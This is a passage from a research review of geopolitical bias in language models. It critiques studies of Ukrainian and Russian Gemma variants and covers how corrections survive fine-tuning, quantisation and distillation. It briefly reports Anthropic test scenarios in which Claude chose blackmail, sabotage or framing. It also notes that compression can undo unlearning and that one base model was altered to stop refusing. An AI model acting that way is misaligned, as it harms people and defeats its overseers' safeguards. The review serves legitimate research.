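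Character conversion could be more useful for balancing the data. A developer could take accounts of the same dispute from Taiwan and the mainland and include every account in both scripts, so that the script no longer predicts the point of view. To check whether this works, the developer could train a second copy of the model on the same accounts, each only in its original script, and then test both copies in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, using more than one name for the state.

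## Ukrainian and Russian versions of one Google model

Ko's results on Taiwan suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its positions. The language of later training may be no better. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three models that other developers had made from it, two for Ukrainian speakers and one for Russian speakers. When the questions were in Russian and asked for careful analysis, the Russian version scored highest for resisting Russian wartime propaganda. One Ukrainian version nearly tied with it, and the other scored far below the other three models.

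### Four related models and ten narratives

The two Ukrainian versions are Lapa, made by volunteers from Ukrainian and Polish universities, and MamayLM, made by INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria. The developer Ilya Gusev made the Russian version, Saiga. Lapa's answers could matter outside research because Lviv Polytechnic, one of the universities involved, expects the model to become a base for Ukrainian state services, educational platforms and media systems.

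Kamińska and Klynina chose ten narratives that the Russian state has used to justify the war. These include the claims that Ukrainians and Russians are "one people", that the United States organised the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 as a coup, and that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime" that needs removing. For each narrative, the models had to divide 100 per cent between Position A, the internationally recognised position, and Position B, the Russian state's.

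The prompts were written in English, Ukrainian and Russian, each in two styles. The analytical prompts told the model to act as a neutral historian, rank the arguments for each position, and not to equalize the number of arguments if the evidence was lopsided. The conversational prompts asked for about three sentences on each position. Both ended by asking for the percentages. Four models, ten narratives, three languages and two styles gave 240 scores.

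Like Ko's index, the scores measure agreement with one position, not how evenly a model treats countries. The recognised position was also always listed first, as Position A, so a model that favours whichever position comes first would score higher.

### Scores in Russian

The table gives the average support for the recognised position when the prompts were analytical and in Russian.

| Model | Adapted for | Average support | Difference from the four-model average | Difference from Gemma |
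|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% | −18.5 | −19.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 70% | +1 | 0 |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% | +8.5 | +7.5 |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% | +9 | +8 |

Lapa gave most of its probability to the Russian state's position on six of the ten narratives. The two models differed most on the "Nazi regime" narrative, where Lapa gave the recognised position 30 per cent and Saiga gave it 95 per cent. Lapa also gave only 30 per cent to the recognised account of Euromaidan. It did better on the killing of civilians in Bucha in 2022, giving the recognised account at least 60 per cent in every language and style.

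On Russia's annexation of Crimea, all four models gave the recognised position exactly 75 per cent. Kamińska and Klynina think the annexation's legal status is so well documented that every model learned it, regardless of later training. That may be right, but these models also seem to give 75 per cent often, since by the paper's account they averaged about that on most prompts. Two of the four also gave word-for-word identical answers. Separately trained models rarely produce identical long answers, so it would be worth ruling out a mistake in running the models or recording their output.

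With only ten questions, small differences in the averages mean little. Saiga leads MamayLM by half a point, and a five-point change on a single question would erase that lead. Kamińska and Klynina ran every prompt five times, but they turned off the randomness in the models' output, and the percentages were the same each time. The repeats therefore don't show how much the scores would change with different wording or narratives.

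The paper reports each model's deviation from the average of all four models, although it describes the results as drift from Gemma. A change in one model's score therefore shifts the deviations of all four. If Lapa's score fell by 12 points and the other three stayed the same, the average would fall by 3, so Lapa would appear to drop by 9 and each of the others to rise by 3. Between the English and Russian analytical prompts, Lapa's deviation fell by 9 points per question, from −9.5 to −18.5, while Saiga's rose by 3.5, from +5.5 to +9. Nearly all of Saiga's apparent improvement in Russian could thus be a by-product of Lapa's decline. Kamińska and Klynina instead take it as evidence that Russian prompts bring out a stronger resistance to disinformation in Saiga.

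### How the models treated propaganda claims

Lapa and Saiga listed similar facts about the "Nazi regime". Both mentioned Ukraine's democratic institutions, the poor election results of its far-right parties, and the disputed reputation of nationalist figures such as Stepan Bandera. But Saiga labeled the arguments for the Russian position "propaganda and misinformation" and rated them weak before choosing a percentage. Lapa presented similar arguments, such as the origins of the Azov unit's symbols, as legitimate counterarguments with the same standing as the evidence about elections.

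This account is based on a close reading of a few extreme cases and may not hold for the other narratives. If it does hold, adding facts to Lapa would not address the problem, because Lapa already produced the relevant facts but gave them too little weight.

The percentages also don't always match the text before them. On the "one people" narrative in Russian, Gemma listed seven arguments for a distinct Ukrainian nation and six against, and wrote that the evidence for it was significantly stronger, but gave that position only 35 per cent. It gave 75 when asked in the conversational style. The 35 looks more like an error than a sign of political bias, but it lowers Gemma's average by 4 points. If Gemma had given 75 both times, Saiga's lead over it would shrink from 8 points to 4 and MamayLM's from 7.5 to 3.5, while Lapa's deficit would grow from 19.5 to 23.5.

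Prompt style can reverse the apparent effect of adapting a model. With analytical prompts in Russian, MamayLM scored 7.5 points above Gemma. With conversational ones, it scored about 6.5 points below Gemma (about 0.4 below the four-model average, while Gemma was 6.1 above it). MamayLM's own score changed by about 9 points per question between the two styles. Kamińska and Klynina describe this change as a range of nearly ninety points, which is the total over ten questions. A developer who tested only one style could conclude that MamayLM's Ukrainian training had helped or that it had done harm, depending on the style.

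### What the developers say about the training data

Kamińska and Klynina suggest two reasons in Lapa's training data for its low scores. One is that Lapa learned mostly from literary, cultural and everyday Ukrainian, with little political argument, while Saiga's Russian data included journalism, history and rebuttals of propaganda. They present this as a presumption, and the developers' descriptions of the data are evidence against it.

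In the dev.ua interview *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*, Lapa's project leader, Yuriy Paniv, called protection against Russian propaganda a top priority. The team started with pairs of propaganda claims and rebuttals from VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, and used language models to generate more. They built a classifier to estimate how truthful a text is and used it to remove propaganda from the text for Lapa's additional pretraining, which came to about 35 billion tokens. They also trained Lapa to answer questions about such claims with facts.

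Paniv said the team's tests confirmed that this worked. Lapa LLM's page for one version of the model, *lapa v0.1.3 instruct*, repeats the claim without giving figures. That version includes unspecified "alignment fixes". Kamińska and Klynina do not state which version they tested, so some of the disagreement could come from version differences.

The rebuttals may also have been too few to have much effect. Lapa LLM's *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* lists a set called "antipropaganda-safe" with about 5,130 rows and a general Ukrainian set with 959,000, or 187 times as many. Paniv told dev.ua that Lapa would not even give its own name correctly, although the team thought it had included enough examples. But a shortage of rebuttals would explain only why Lapa failed to improve on Gemma, not why it did so much worse.

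Saiga's data also looks different from what Kamińska and Klynina supposed. *Vikhr* (Nikolich, Korolev and colleagues, 2024), a paper on another Russian model, reports that the core of the Saiga dataset came from questioning ChatGPT. Gusev's list in *Saiga datasets* is consistent with this. Judging by their names, the sets contain instructions, chats, role-play and preferences, and none is a collection of news or history. The mixture for the Gemma version may differ from the one in the 2024 paper. Still, much of the Russian text used to fine-tune Saiga seems to have been written by an American model.

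Saiga also started from a different version of Gemma. According to the hosting company Featherless' page *saiga_gemma3_12b* (2025), Gusev began with a copy that someone else had altered to stop refusing requests. Ko found that a similar alteration changed Qwen's answers on Taiwan considerably but NVIDIA's hardly at all. Saiga's lead over the ordinary Gemma could therefore come entirely from this alteration rather than from its Russian data. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that researchers measuring language skills need to compare an adapted model with the exact version its developers started from to isolate the effect of the adaptation.

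### Why thin Russian coverage is not enough

The second suggestion is that Lapa had little training in Russian, so when asked in Russian it relied on what Gemma had learned from Russian text, some of it from Russian sources. But then Lapa should have scored about the same as Gemma, which scored 70 per cent, and Lapa scored only 50.5. The explanation also does not fit Lapa's results in other languages. With analytical prompts, Lapa scored 12 points below the four-model average in Ukrainian, the language it was built for, and 9.5 points below in English.

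MamayLM is the best evidence against it. INSAIT's *MamayLM v1.0* describes training on 81 billion tokens of Ukrainian and English and mentions no Russian text, yet MamayLM scored 77.5 per cent in Russian. Kamińska and Klynina call it the Bulgarian variant, after its makers' country, so readers may miss that it was adapted for Ukrainian, as Lapa was. The two models' scores in Russian are 27 points apart, almost as far as Lapa's is from Saiga's. Kamińska and Klynina's "Fine-Tuning Paradox", in which Ukrainian training weakens resistance to Russian propaganda and Russian training strengthens it, is therefore mostly a finding about Lapa.

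INSAIT's data included Ukrainian news and a larger model's generated questions and answers about Ukrainian history and culture. This material might have helped MamayLM, but nobody has trained a version without it to check.

Lapa may also have lost some general ability to weigh evidence. Nikolich and colleagues noticed in early experiments that extra pretraining on Russian could leave a model worse than the original even on Russian tests, and they changed their training method to prevent this. INSAIT mixed in some English text for a similar reason. Lapa's developers changed the model more deeply than most, replacing 80,000 of its roughly 250,000 tokens with Ukrainian ones, although they report no loss of quality. Kamińska and Klynina's prompts cannot distinguish a general weakness from a political one, because all ten concern the same war. A control question on another subject, such as whether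 the Moon landings were staged, could do so. If Lapa also split its probability evenly there, its low scores would be weak evidence of its view of Russia.

### Balance by origin and balance by position

Most of the balanced datasets in the earlier sections are balanced by origin, with set amounts of data from each language or country, but this doesn't determine which arguments the data contains. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 Ukrainian and 1,000 Russian texts about Euromaidan, and 900 of the Ukrainian texts describe it as a popular uprising. If the Russian texts come from state media and only 100 of them agree, the dataset is evenly split, 1,000 to 1,000. If they come from exiled journalists and 800 agree, the split is 1,700 to 300, even though the dataset is just as balanced by origin. If ChatGPT wrote the Russian texts, as it did much of Saiga's data, they may not represent anyone in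 Russia.

Balancing by position means choosing texts based on what they argue. It suits questions that informed people disagree about, such as how much NATO's expansion contributed to the war, but not well-documented events such as the killings in Bucha.

Sorting texts by position is harder than sorting them by language or topic. A rebuttal repeats the claim it rebuts, so a search for words like "denazification" finds both propaganda and fact-checks. This matters because Lapa's and Saiga's answers contained similar claims but treated them differently. A useful label would record whether a text asserts a claim, reports that someone else made it, or argues against it.

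Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, ran into this problem when they trained a model for 34 European languages on roughly equal amounts of text in each language at the beginning and end of its training. They blocked websites known for spreading Russian propaganda, but still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5 per cent of the total. This probably removed much propaganda, but sorting by topic cannot separate a denial of the Bucha killings from a Russian exile's report on them. The team applied this filter only to Russian text, but the Russian state broadcaster RT also publishes in English, Spanish and Arabic. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found RT's material in Common Crawl,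 the public web archive that supplies much of the text for training open models.

Lapa's developers came closer to selecting texts by position, since their classifier judged a text's claims as well as its subject. Lapa still had the lowest scores of the four models. Selecting texts by their arguments accounts for differences in position that balancing by origin misses, but on this evidence it does not guarantee the intended result.

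## Whether a correction survives into later models

Lapa, MamayLM and Saiga are all adaptations of Gemma 3, and Google has since released Gemma 4. Anyone who wants a Ukrainian or Russian version of the newer model must repeat the adaptation, and the result may differ. A correction for geopolitical tilt must also be repeated for each new model, and it can fail sooner if developers train the corrected model further, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or use its answers to train a different model. Researchers have studied all of these steps, but they have mostly tested safety, knowledge or refusals, and rarely how a model judges countries.

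### Further training

Companies that adopt an open model often fine-tune it on their own material, such as customer enquiries or legal documents, and may undo earlier fine-tuning without noticing. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to "elasticity", a fine-tuned model's tendency, when trained further, to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

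Their explanation treats training as data compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. A model has a limited number of weights, so it cannot compress every dataset perfectly, and it loses least overall by favouring the largest. When new data disturbs the weights, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for every dataset

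Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as a balanced dataset, further training should damage what the model learned from the balanced data about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The result predicts only orders of magnitude. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of texts, and it treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, although developers train on them one after another.

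In one experiment, the team fine-tuned three Llama models on data for following instructions, truthfulness or safety, and saved three copies of each model along the way. They then trained later copies to imitate the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Going back to an earlier copy's answers was easier, with a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only just (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the two errors come from different answers, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

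To test the return to pretrained behaviour more directly, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the largest number of desirable examples performed best at first, but a little opposite training made them decline fastest and left them worse than the others. The decline then levelled off, which the team takes as a sign that the models were already close to their pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had more pretraining. A larger set of balanced data would therefore not necessarily make a correction last longer.

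These experiments did not involve countries, and training on the opposite behaviour is a harsher test than fine-tuning on customer enquiries. But the theory can still be used to predict what would happen to Qwen 2.5. In Bladon and Bent's English test, the base model scored −0.15 for China and the chat model +2.91. Suppose a few thousand balanced examples brought the chat model's score down to 0. The correction would use less data than pretraining or Alibaba's post-training, so further training should damage it first, and the score should climb back towards +2.91. Only longer training would also wear down Alibaba's post-training and move the score towards the base model's. If a tilt came from pretraining, the base model would have it too, so this longer training would not return the score to neutral.

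The little evidence on politics is mixed. Waight and colleagues found that the pro-government lean they had given Llama 2 survived ordinary English post-training. The state-media text that caused the lean was tiny compared with the model's original pretraining data, so the effect of a small dataset can last longer than elasticity would suggest. But Ozerov found that the original lean can resurface in versions of Qwen that other developers had fine-tuned to reduce it. Ozerov tested finished models, so the results cannot show whether the lean came back during later training or had never fully gone.

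### Compression

Developers usually compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a method called quantisation. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and the software rounds it to the nearest one. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.32 helps produce a geopolitical tilt. Fine-tuning changes the weight to 0.34, which is enough to alter the model's answers. Compression then rounds both 0.32 and 0.34 to 0.3, which erases the change. A change to 0.36 would have survived, because 0.36 rounds to 0.4.

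Compressing a model can restore knowledge it was trained to forget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied methods for making a model forget particular texts, such as news articles or books. With methods designed to also preserve the model's general abilities, the model retained 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83 per cent after compression to 4 bits. Preserving those abilities requires keeping the changes to the weights small, and compression rounds the weights, which can erase small changes.

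A correction of geopolitical tilt would also aim to leave everything else intact, so it may be fragile for the same reason. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Perplexity's correction was fragile. The researchers tested the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 by writing the opening of the model's reply and letting it continue, which can bring out refusals that ordinary questions miss. The uncompressed model resisted censorship, but a compressed copy gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position. This result concerns political refusals, and nobody has shown the same for the log-odds between two countries. It is still a good reason to test the compressed version of a model, because many people run that version.

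### Distillation into another model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is an efficient way to pass on an ability such as mathematical reasoning, and it might also pass on a political tilt or its correction.

DeepSeek created a large natural experiment when it distilled R1 into six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama, using about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 prompts that R1 had refused or answered with a stock reply. The smaller models refused or gave a stock reply to only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the prompts, or about 15 to 30 each. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen. In some, the model wrote some reasoning before it refused, though occasionally this was just an introduction of itself as DeepSeek-R1.

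Censorship was nearly absent, probably because the examples were mostly math, which gave the student model little chance to learn how its teacher answers questions about Taiwan. To see the effect of including political examples, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's stock replies about Taiwan. They then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

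| Added examples about Taiwan | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10, chosen to cover different subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10, with the same refusal as every answer | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples are about 1 per cent of the training data. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese topics, which none of the added examples covered. A developer could therefore accidentally introduce a political behaviour if a filter misses a few such answers.

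Ten even-handed answers might not correct a tilt as easily. A stock reply is nearly the same every time, and the fixed refusal, the most uniform response, spread best, while an even-handed judgement depends on the facts of each dispute. Qwen may also have been unusually receptive, since Alibaba had already trained it for the Chinese market. And because the team counted only refusals and stock replies, a student could have picked up its teacher's tilt toward China in ordinary answers without affecting these figures.

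Reporting on newer models also suggests that censorship does not always pass to the student. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs and a model distilled from it that said the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". This is only one question, but the models differed in what they said about a disputed fact, not just in their willingness to answer.

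Filtering out political answers may not stop a teacher model from passing its political leaning to a student model if the two are closely related. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards.

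The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Training Qwen 2.5 on the same numbers did not make it prefer owls. Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, cannot move a student away from the teacher if both start from the same weights. The teacher's habits leave faint traces in everything it writes, and only a model with nearly the same weights responds to those traces in the same way.

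Nobody has shown that preferences between countries transfer between models the way a preference for owls does. If they do, it matters a great deal whether the teacher and student share a base model. A company that distils its corrected model into a fresh copy of the same base might transfer the correction even through mathematics problems, but an uncorrected teacher would transfer its bias just as easily. Between unrelated models, such as R1 and Llama, only the visible content of the examples should matter. The same would apply when NVIDIA uses Qwen to generate training data, as long as the student is not itself built on Qwen.

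Inkling, a recent model from the American company Thinking Machines, is a possible example. According to Fortune (2026), Thinking Machines generated early post-training data for it using Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Ozerov tested Inkling and 24 other models and charted the results in an order that appears to run from most to least favourable to China. Inkling is 19th, next to Claude Opus 5.5, while Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, is fourth. Either little of Kimi's lean reached Inkling, or later training removed it. This is weak evidence that such data is safe in general, because it is unclear whether the generated data touched on politics at all.

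### Microsoft's reasons for training from scratch

In 2026, Microsoft changed how it builds its own models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) presents a reasoning model that the company trained from scratch without distilling any outside model. The company says it wanted more control, because a model that imitates another is "fundamentally tied to the design choices of its teacher" and adapts poorly to new situations. It also wanted to be able to trace what shaped the model, arguing that developers who cannot do this cannot fully understand or reliably improve a model.

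Political bias is not one of these two reasons, although both apply to it. There were also commercial reasons. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* recounts that Microsoft had built its Phi models partly by distilling OpenAI's, and that the two companies loosened their partnership in April 2026.

Avoiding distillation removes one way a model can pick up a geopolitical tilt from earlier models, but several others remain. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says that the team used no model-generated text in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. But the team used language models to judge the quality of some documents and to decide which passages to keep, and it used a small Qwen model to find documents that repeat each other's content. These tools could not add text to the data, but a tool that rated one country's newspapers as lower in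 quality would still change what the new model learned. There is no evidence that this happened.

Microsoft also distilled its own models. It trained separate specialists in science, coding, and helpfulness and safety from one base model, then trained a single model on their outputs. If that final model started from the same base, it met the condition for subliminal transfer, and any specialist's preference between countries could have passed to it. Microsoft's model may well be less affected by any Chinese company's choices than MAI-DS-R1 was, but only a test could show whether its answers treat China and the United States more evenly.

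### What became of the two versions of R1

R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 were both corrections of DeepSeek's R1, which the company soon replaced. According to a count reported by China Media Project, DeepSeek's May 2025 update gave far fewer complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese than the original R1. DeepSeek then released V3.1, V3.2 and the V4 models.

The corrected versions have meanwhile dropped out of use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, no provider has served Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025. BazaarLink, a smaller reseller, lists Perplexity's R1 1776 as retired on 1 May 2026. The weights of both remain public, so anyone with enough hardware can still run them, but few people will choose a model from early 2025 over a better, cheaper one.

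Neither company appears to have repeated the correction on a later DeepSeek model. In mid-2026, Microsoft's retirement schedule for its cloud service did not list MAI-DS-R1. The schedule included an August retirement date for the original R1, and in it Microsoft recommended that DeepSeek V3.1 users move to V4-Flash or V4-Pro, which are DeepSeek's own versions. Customers who switched would get whatever political behaviour DeepSeek had trained into the new model.

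Others could not easily repeat the work either. Microsoft used 350,000 internally built examples on blocked topics, and Perplexity has not said where its answers came from.

### How tilt changes from one generation to the next

If successive models from one company had the same tilt, a correction made for one might at least transfer to the next with little adjustment. OpenAI's models offer some evidence of a shared tilt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five of them, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey answers from 107 countries and territories. By default, all five expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's survey answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. The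 study covers survey values, not judgements of countries, but it shows that a tilt can persist through several models when nobody sets out to remove it.

Alibaba's models changed much more. Yang and colleagues gave four generations of Qwen the same politically sensitive images and names, such as a photograph of a detention facility in Xinjiang, and collected 2,412 answers from each. The lengths in the table exclude refusals and formatting.

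| Model | Refused | Advanced the government's narrative | Median length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

The answers that advanced the government's narrative also became more direct. The share that openly endorsed the government rose from 47 to 75 per cent. The share that substituted something harmless, for example by describing tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade, fell from 74 to 66 per cent. Some answers did both. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 per cent of the refusals but under 5 per cent of the answers that advanced the government's narrative.

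Four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically. They would fall in perfect upward order by chance 1 time in 24, and counting a perfect downward order as well gives the p-value of 0.083 that Yang and colleagues report. But whatever caused the change, a dataset that corrected the 2024 model's most frequent fault, refusing to answer, would do little for the 2025 model. That model refuses less than 5 per cent of the time and is much more likely to give a fluent answer that favours the government.

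Current models vary widely in Ozerov's test of October 2026. DeepSeek R1 ranks first on the chart, ahead of all the newer Chinese models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks fifth. The lower rank of V4.1 Flash is not clear evidence of progress, because the model often refuses political questions. Its rank depends partly on whether the chart counts a refusal as 0, as the maximum score in China's favour, or not at all. Solar Pro 4, from South Korea, ranks seventh, the highest of any model from outside China.

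Developers who build a national model on someone else's base can change the base between versions, which adds a further complication. AI Singapore built SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Llama and Gemma before it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B in November 2025. Comparing the versions on disputes in the South China Sea would show how much of each base model's tilt remains in the finished model. This would be more informative than most comparisons between companies, because the same organisation adapted all of the models for the same users.

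### Why the effect must be measured again

A developer can apply the same balanced dataset to every new model, but its effect depends on where the model starts. A hypothetical dataset that lowers a model's log-odds for China by 2.9 would bring Qwen 2.5 from +2.91 to almost 0. The same change would take GLM 4, which Bladon and Bent measured at −0.10, to −3.0, and GLM 4 would then favour China's opponent by odds of about 20 to 1. The size of the change would also vary between models, which makes the result even harder to predict.

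Microsoft's engineers found that a dataset's effect can reverse as a model grows. They compared two mixtures of pretraining data, one with extra science and mathematics and one that was about half computer code. Small models trained on the science mixture predicted scientific text better. When the engineers trained models with 23 billion active weights on about 20 trillion tokens, the science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it partway through. They suspect the reversal came from two repetitive sources of science text, which helped small models but gave large ones too little new material. The finding is about science, but a culturally balanced dataset made by rephrasing a few dozen survey questions, as some were, could have the same weakness.

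The test may also need updating. When Ozerov required answers in a fixed yes-or-no format, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Bladon and Bent's log-odds depend on a similar fixed format. The models they tested are small and mostly a few years old. A newer model that recognises the test might answer it evenly and still favour one side in ordinary conversation, so a developer would have to check the log-odds against free-form answers.

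The yes-or-no format may also explain some of the large gap that Ko measured between Simplified and Traditional characters on Taiwan. Ozerov found more pro-China answers in Simplified characters too, but the difference was small in open-ended answers and much larger in multiple-choice ones.

A model's lean can also depend on where a developer uses it. Some models became more favourable to China when a system prompt placed them at a company in mainland China instead of one in the United States. Chinese models usually leaned less when they ran inside software for coding agents. Conditions in the products of 2026 may therefore be quite different from those in the chat window where a developer verified a correction in 2025.

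### Starting earlier, in pretraining

Since each new base model can bring back an old bias, developers might do better to balance the pretraining text. In *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested a simple change to that text. They trained small models from scratch on English-language news from 17 countries, and placed a label before each article with its web address, country or continent. The labels helped a single global model predict each region's news about as well as a model trained only on that region. Web addresses alone provided much of the benefit. But labels could not make up for regions that were missing from the data, so balanced coverage was still necessary.

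This fits the work by Sahu and colleagues, whose labels preserved cultural differences during post-training. Neither study tested how models judge disputes between countries. Labels might help with that by teaching a model to attribute a claim to a particular country's press, as in "Chinese newspapers report this" instead of "this is true". But they could also undermine a correction. A model that separates national viewpoints very well may give Chinese users the Chinese view and American users the American one, and its answers to unlabeled questions would still depend on which country supplied the most text.

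Balanced coverage also competes with other aims. More than half of the 30 trillion tokens in the main pretraining of Microsoft's model were computer code. The company had 8.1 trillion tokens of multilingual text available but sampled it more sparingly than any other category, because it chose the mixture to minimise prediction error on tests that included science, mathematics and code. A developer who wanted to balance coverage of countries would have to add a measure of geopolitical evenness to those tests and decide how much scientific or coding ability to give up for it.

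## Effects on accuracy, safety and unrelated answers

Balanced training could harm more than a model's scientific and coding ability. A fine-tuned model may improve only on the questions its developer tests, or change its answers on subjects its training data never mentioned. It may also become more likely to help with dangerous requests, or start to treat documented events as matters of opinion. Little of the research on these effects involves judgements of countries, but developers can use it to decide which side effects to test for.

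### When training changes too little

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, encountered this problem while correcting a different fault. In fictional test scenarios where Claude Sonnet 4 could achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it did so 22 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and more data of this kind reduced it to about 1 per cent.

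However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A dataset much less like the test, in which Claude gave users careful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked better. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did best on an older version of the audit. Lindsey (2026) likewise writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

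A correction for geopolitical tilt could fail in the same way. If a developer trained Qwen on border incidents like those in Bladon and Bent's test, the model might learn to choose "A" and "B" equally often and still favour China in an essay. A good score on that test would then no longer be evidence about the model's other answers. An equivalent of the advice data might pair users' questions about how to mediate a dispute between two states with answers explaining why the same conduct deserves the same judgement whoever is responsible. Nobody has tested this on judgements of countries.

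### When training changes too much

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread much further than intended. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, most covering a single subject. The right-leaning economics answers, for example, favoured free markets but never named a party or politician. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The team then asked about subjects that the training data didn't cover, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had a language model score the political lean of each answer from 0 to 1. In the table, a positive number is an average shift to the left.

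| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice stressing systemic causes | 50 | +0.152 |

The experiment on musical taste is the most relevant to cultural data. One set of 100 answers expressed a preference for country music, and another for pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set mentioned politics, but fine-tuning on the first moved GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects to the political right, and fine-tuning on the second moved them to the left. The model apparently associated each taste with a type of person and gave more answers that matched that person's views. Fine-tuning on songs, recipes and festivals from one country might similarly change a model's answers about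 that country's government or rivals. Graham and colleagues measured American left-right politics, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on balanced economics answers also ended up to the right of the original. Graham and colleagues infer that the balanced answers had right-leaning implications relative to the original model. But they note that language models usually lean left, so the model may have moved towards the middle. Either way, developers cannot assume that training on balanced examples will leave a model's other opinions unchanged.

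The shifts also appeared when models chose between fixed answers, with no language model grading them. They were smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics. Mixing in an equal amount of general data only partly reduced the shifts. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten categories, while the right-leaning one differed in only two. Apart from one model trained on false claims about food safety, every model scored within one percentage point of the original on school mathematics, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the shifts.

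Fine-tuning can change a model's political answers without making them consistently more liberal or more conservative. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South. Both moved away from the original model in similar ways, with more support for gun rights as well as for abortion, although Terry had expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The training may have taught the models to state opinions, which the original tended to deny having. It may also have made them less coherent. When asked to explain a score on abortion, one replied with a sentence about taco ingredients. To separate these general effects from the effect of cultural content, a developer needs a comparison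 model trained on equally short, opinionated answers about something else.

### Weaker safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests even when the new data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this effect for ordinary, widely used datasets, though it was smaller than with data chosen to cause harm. More recent work shows that the language of the data also matters.

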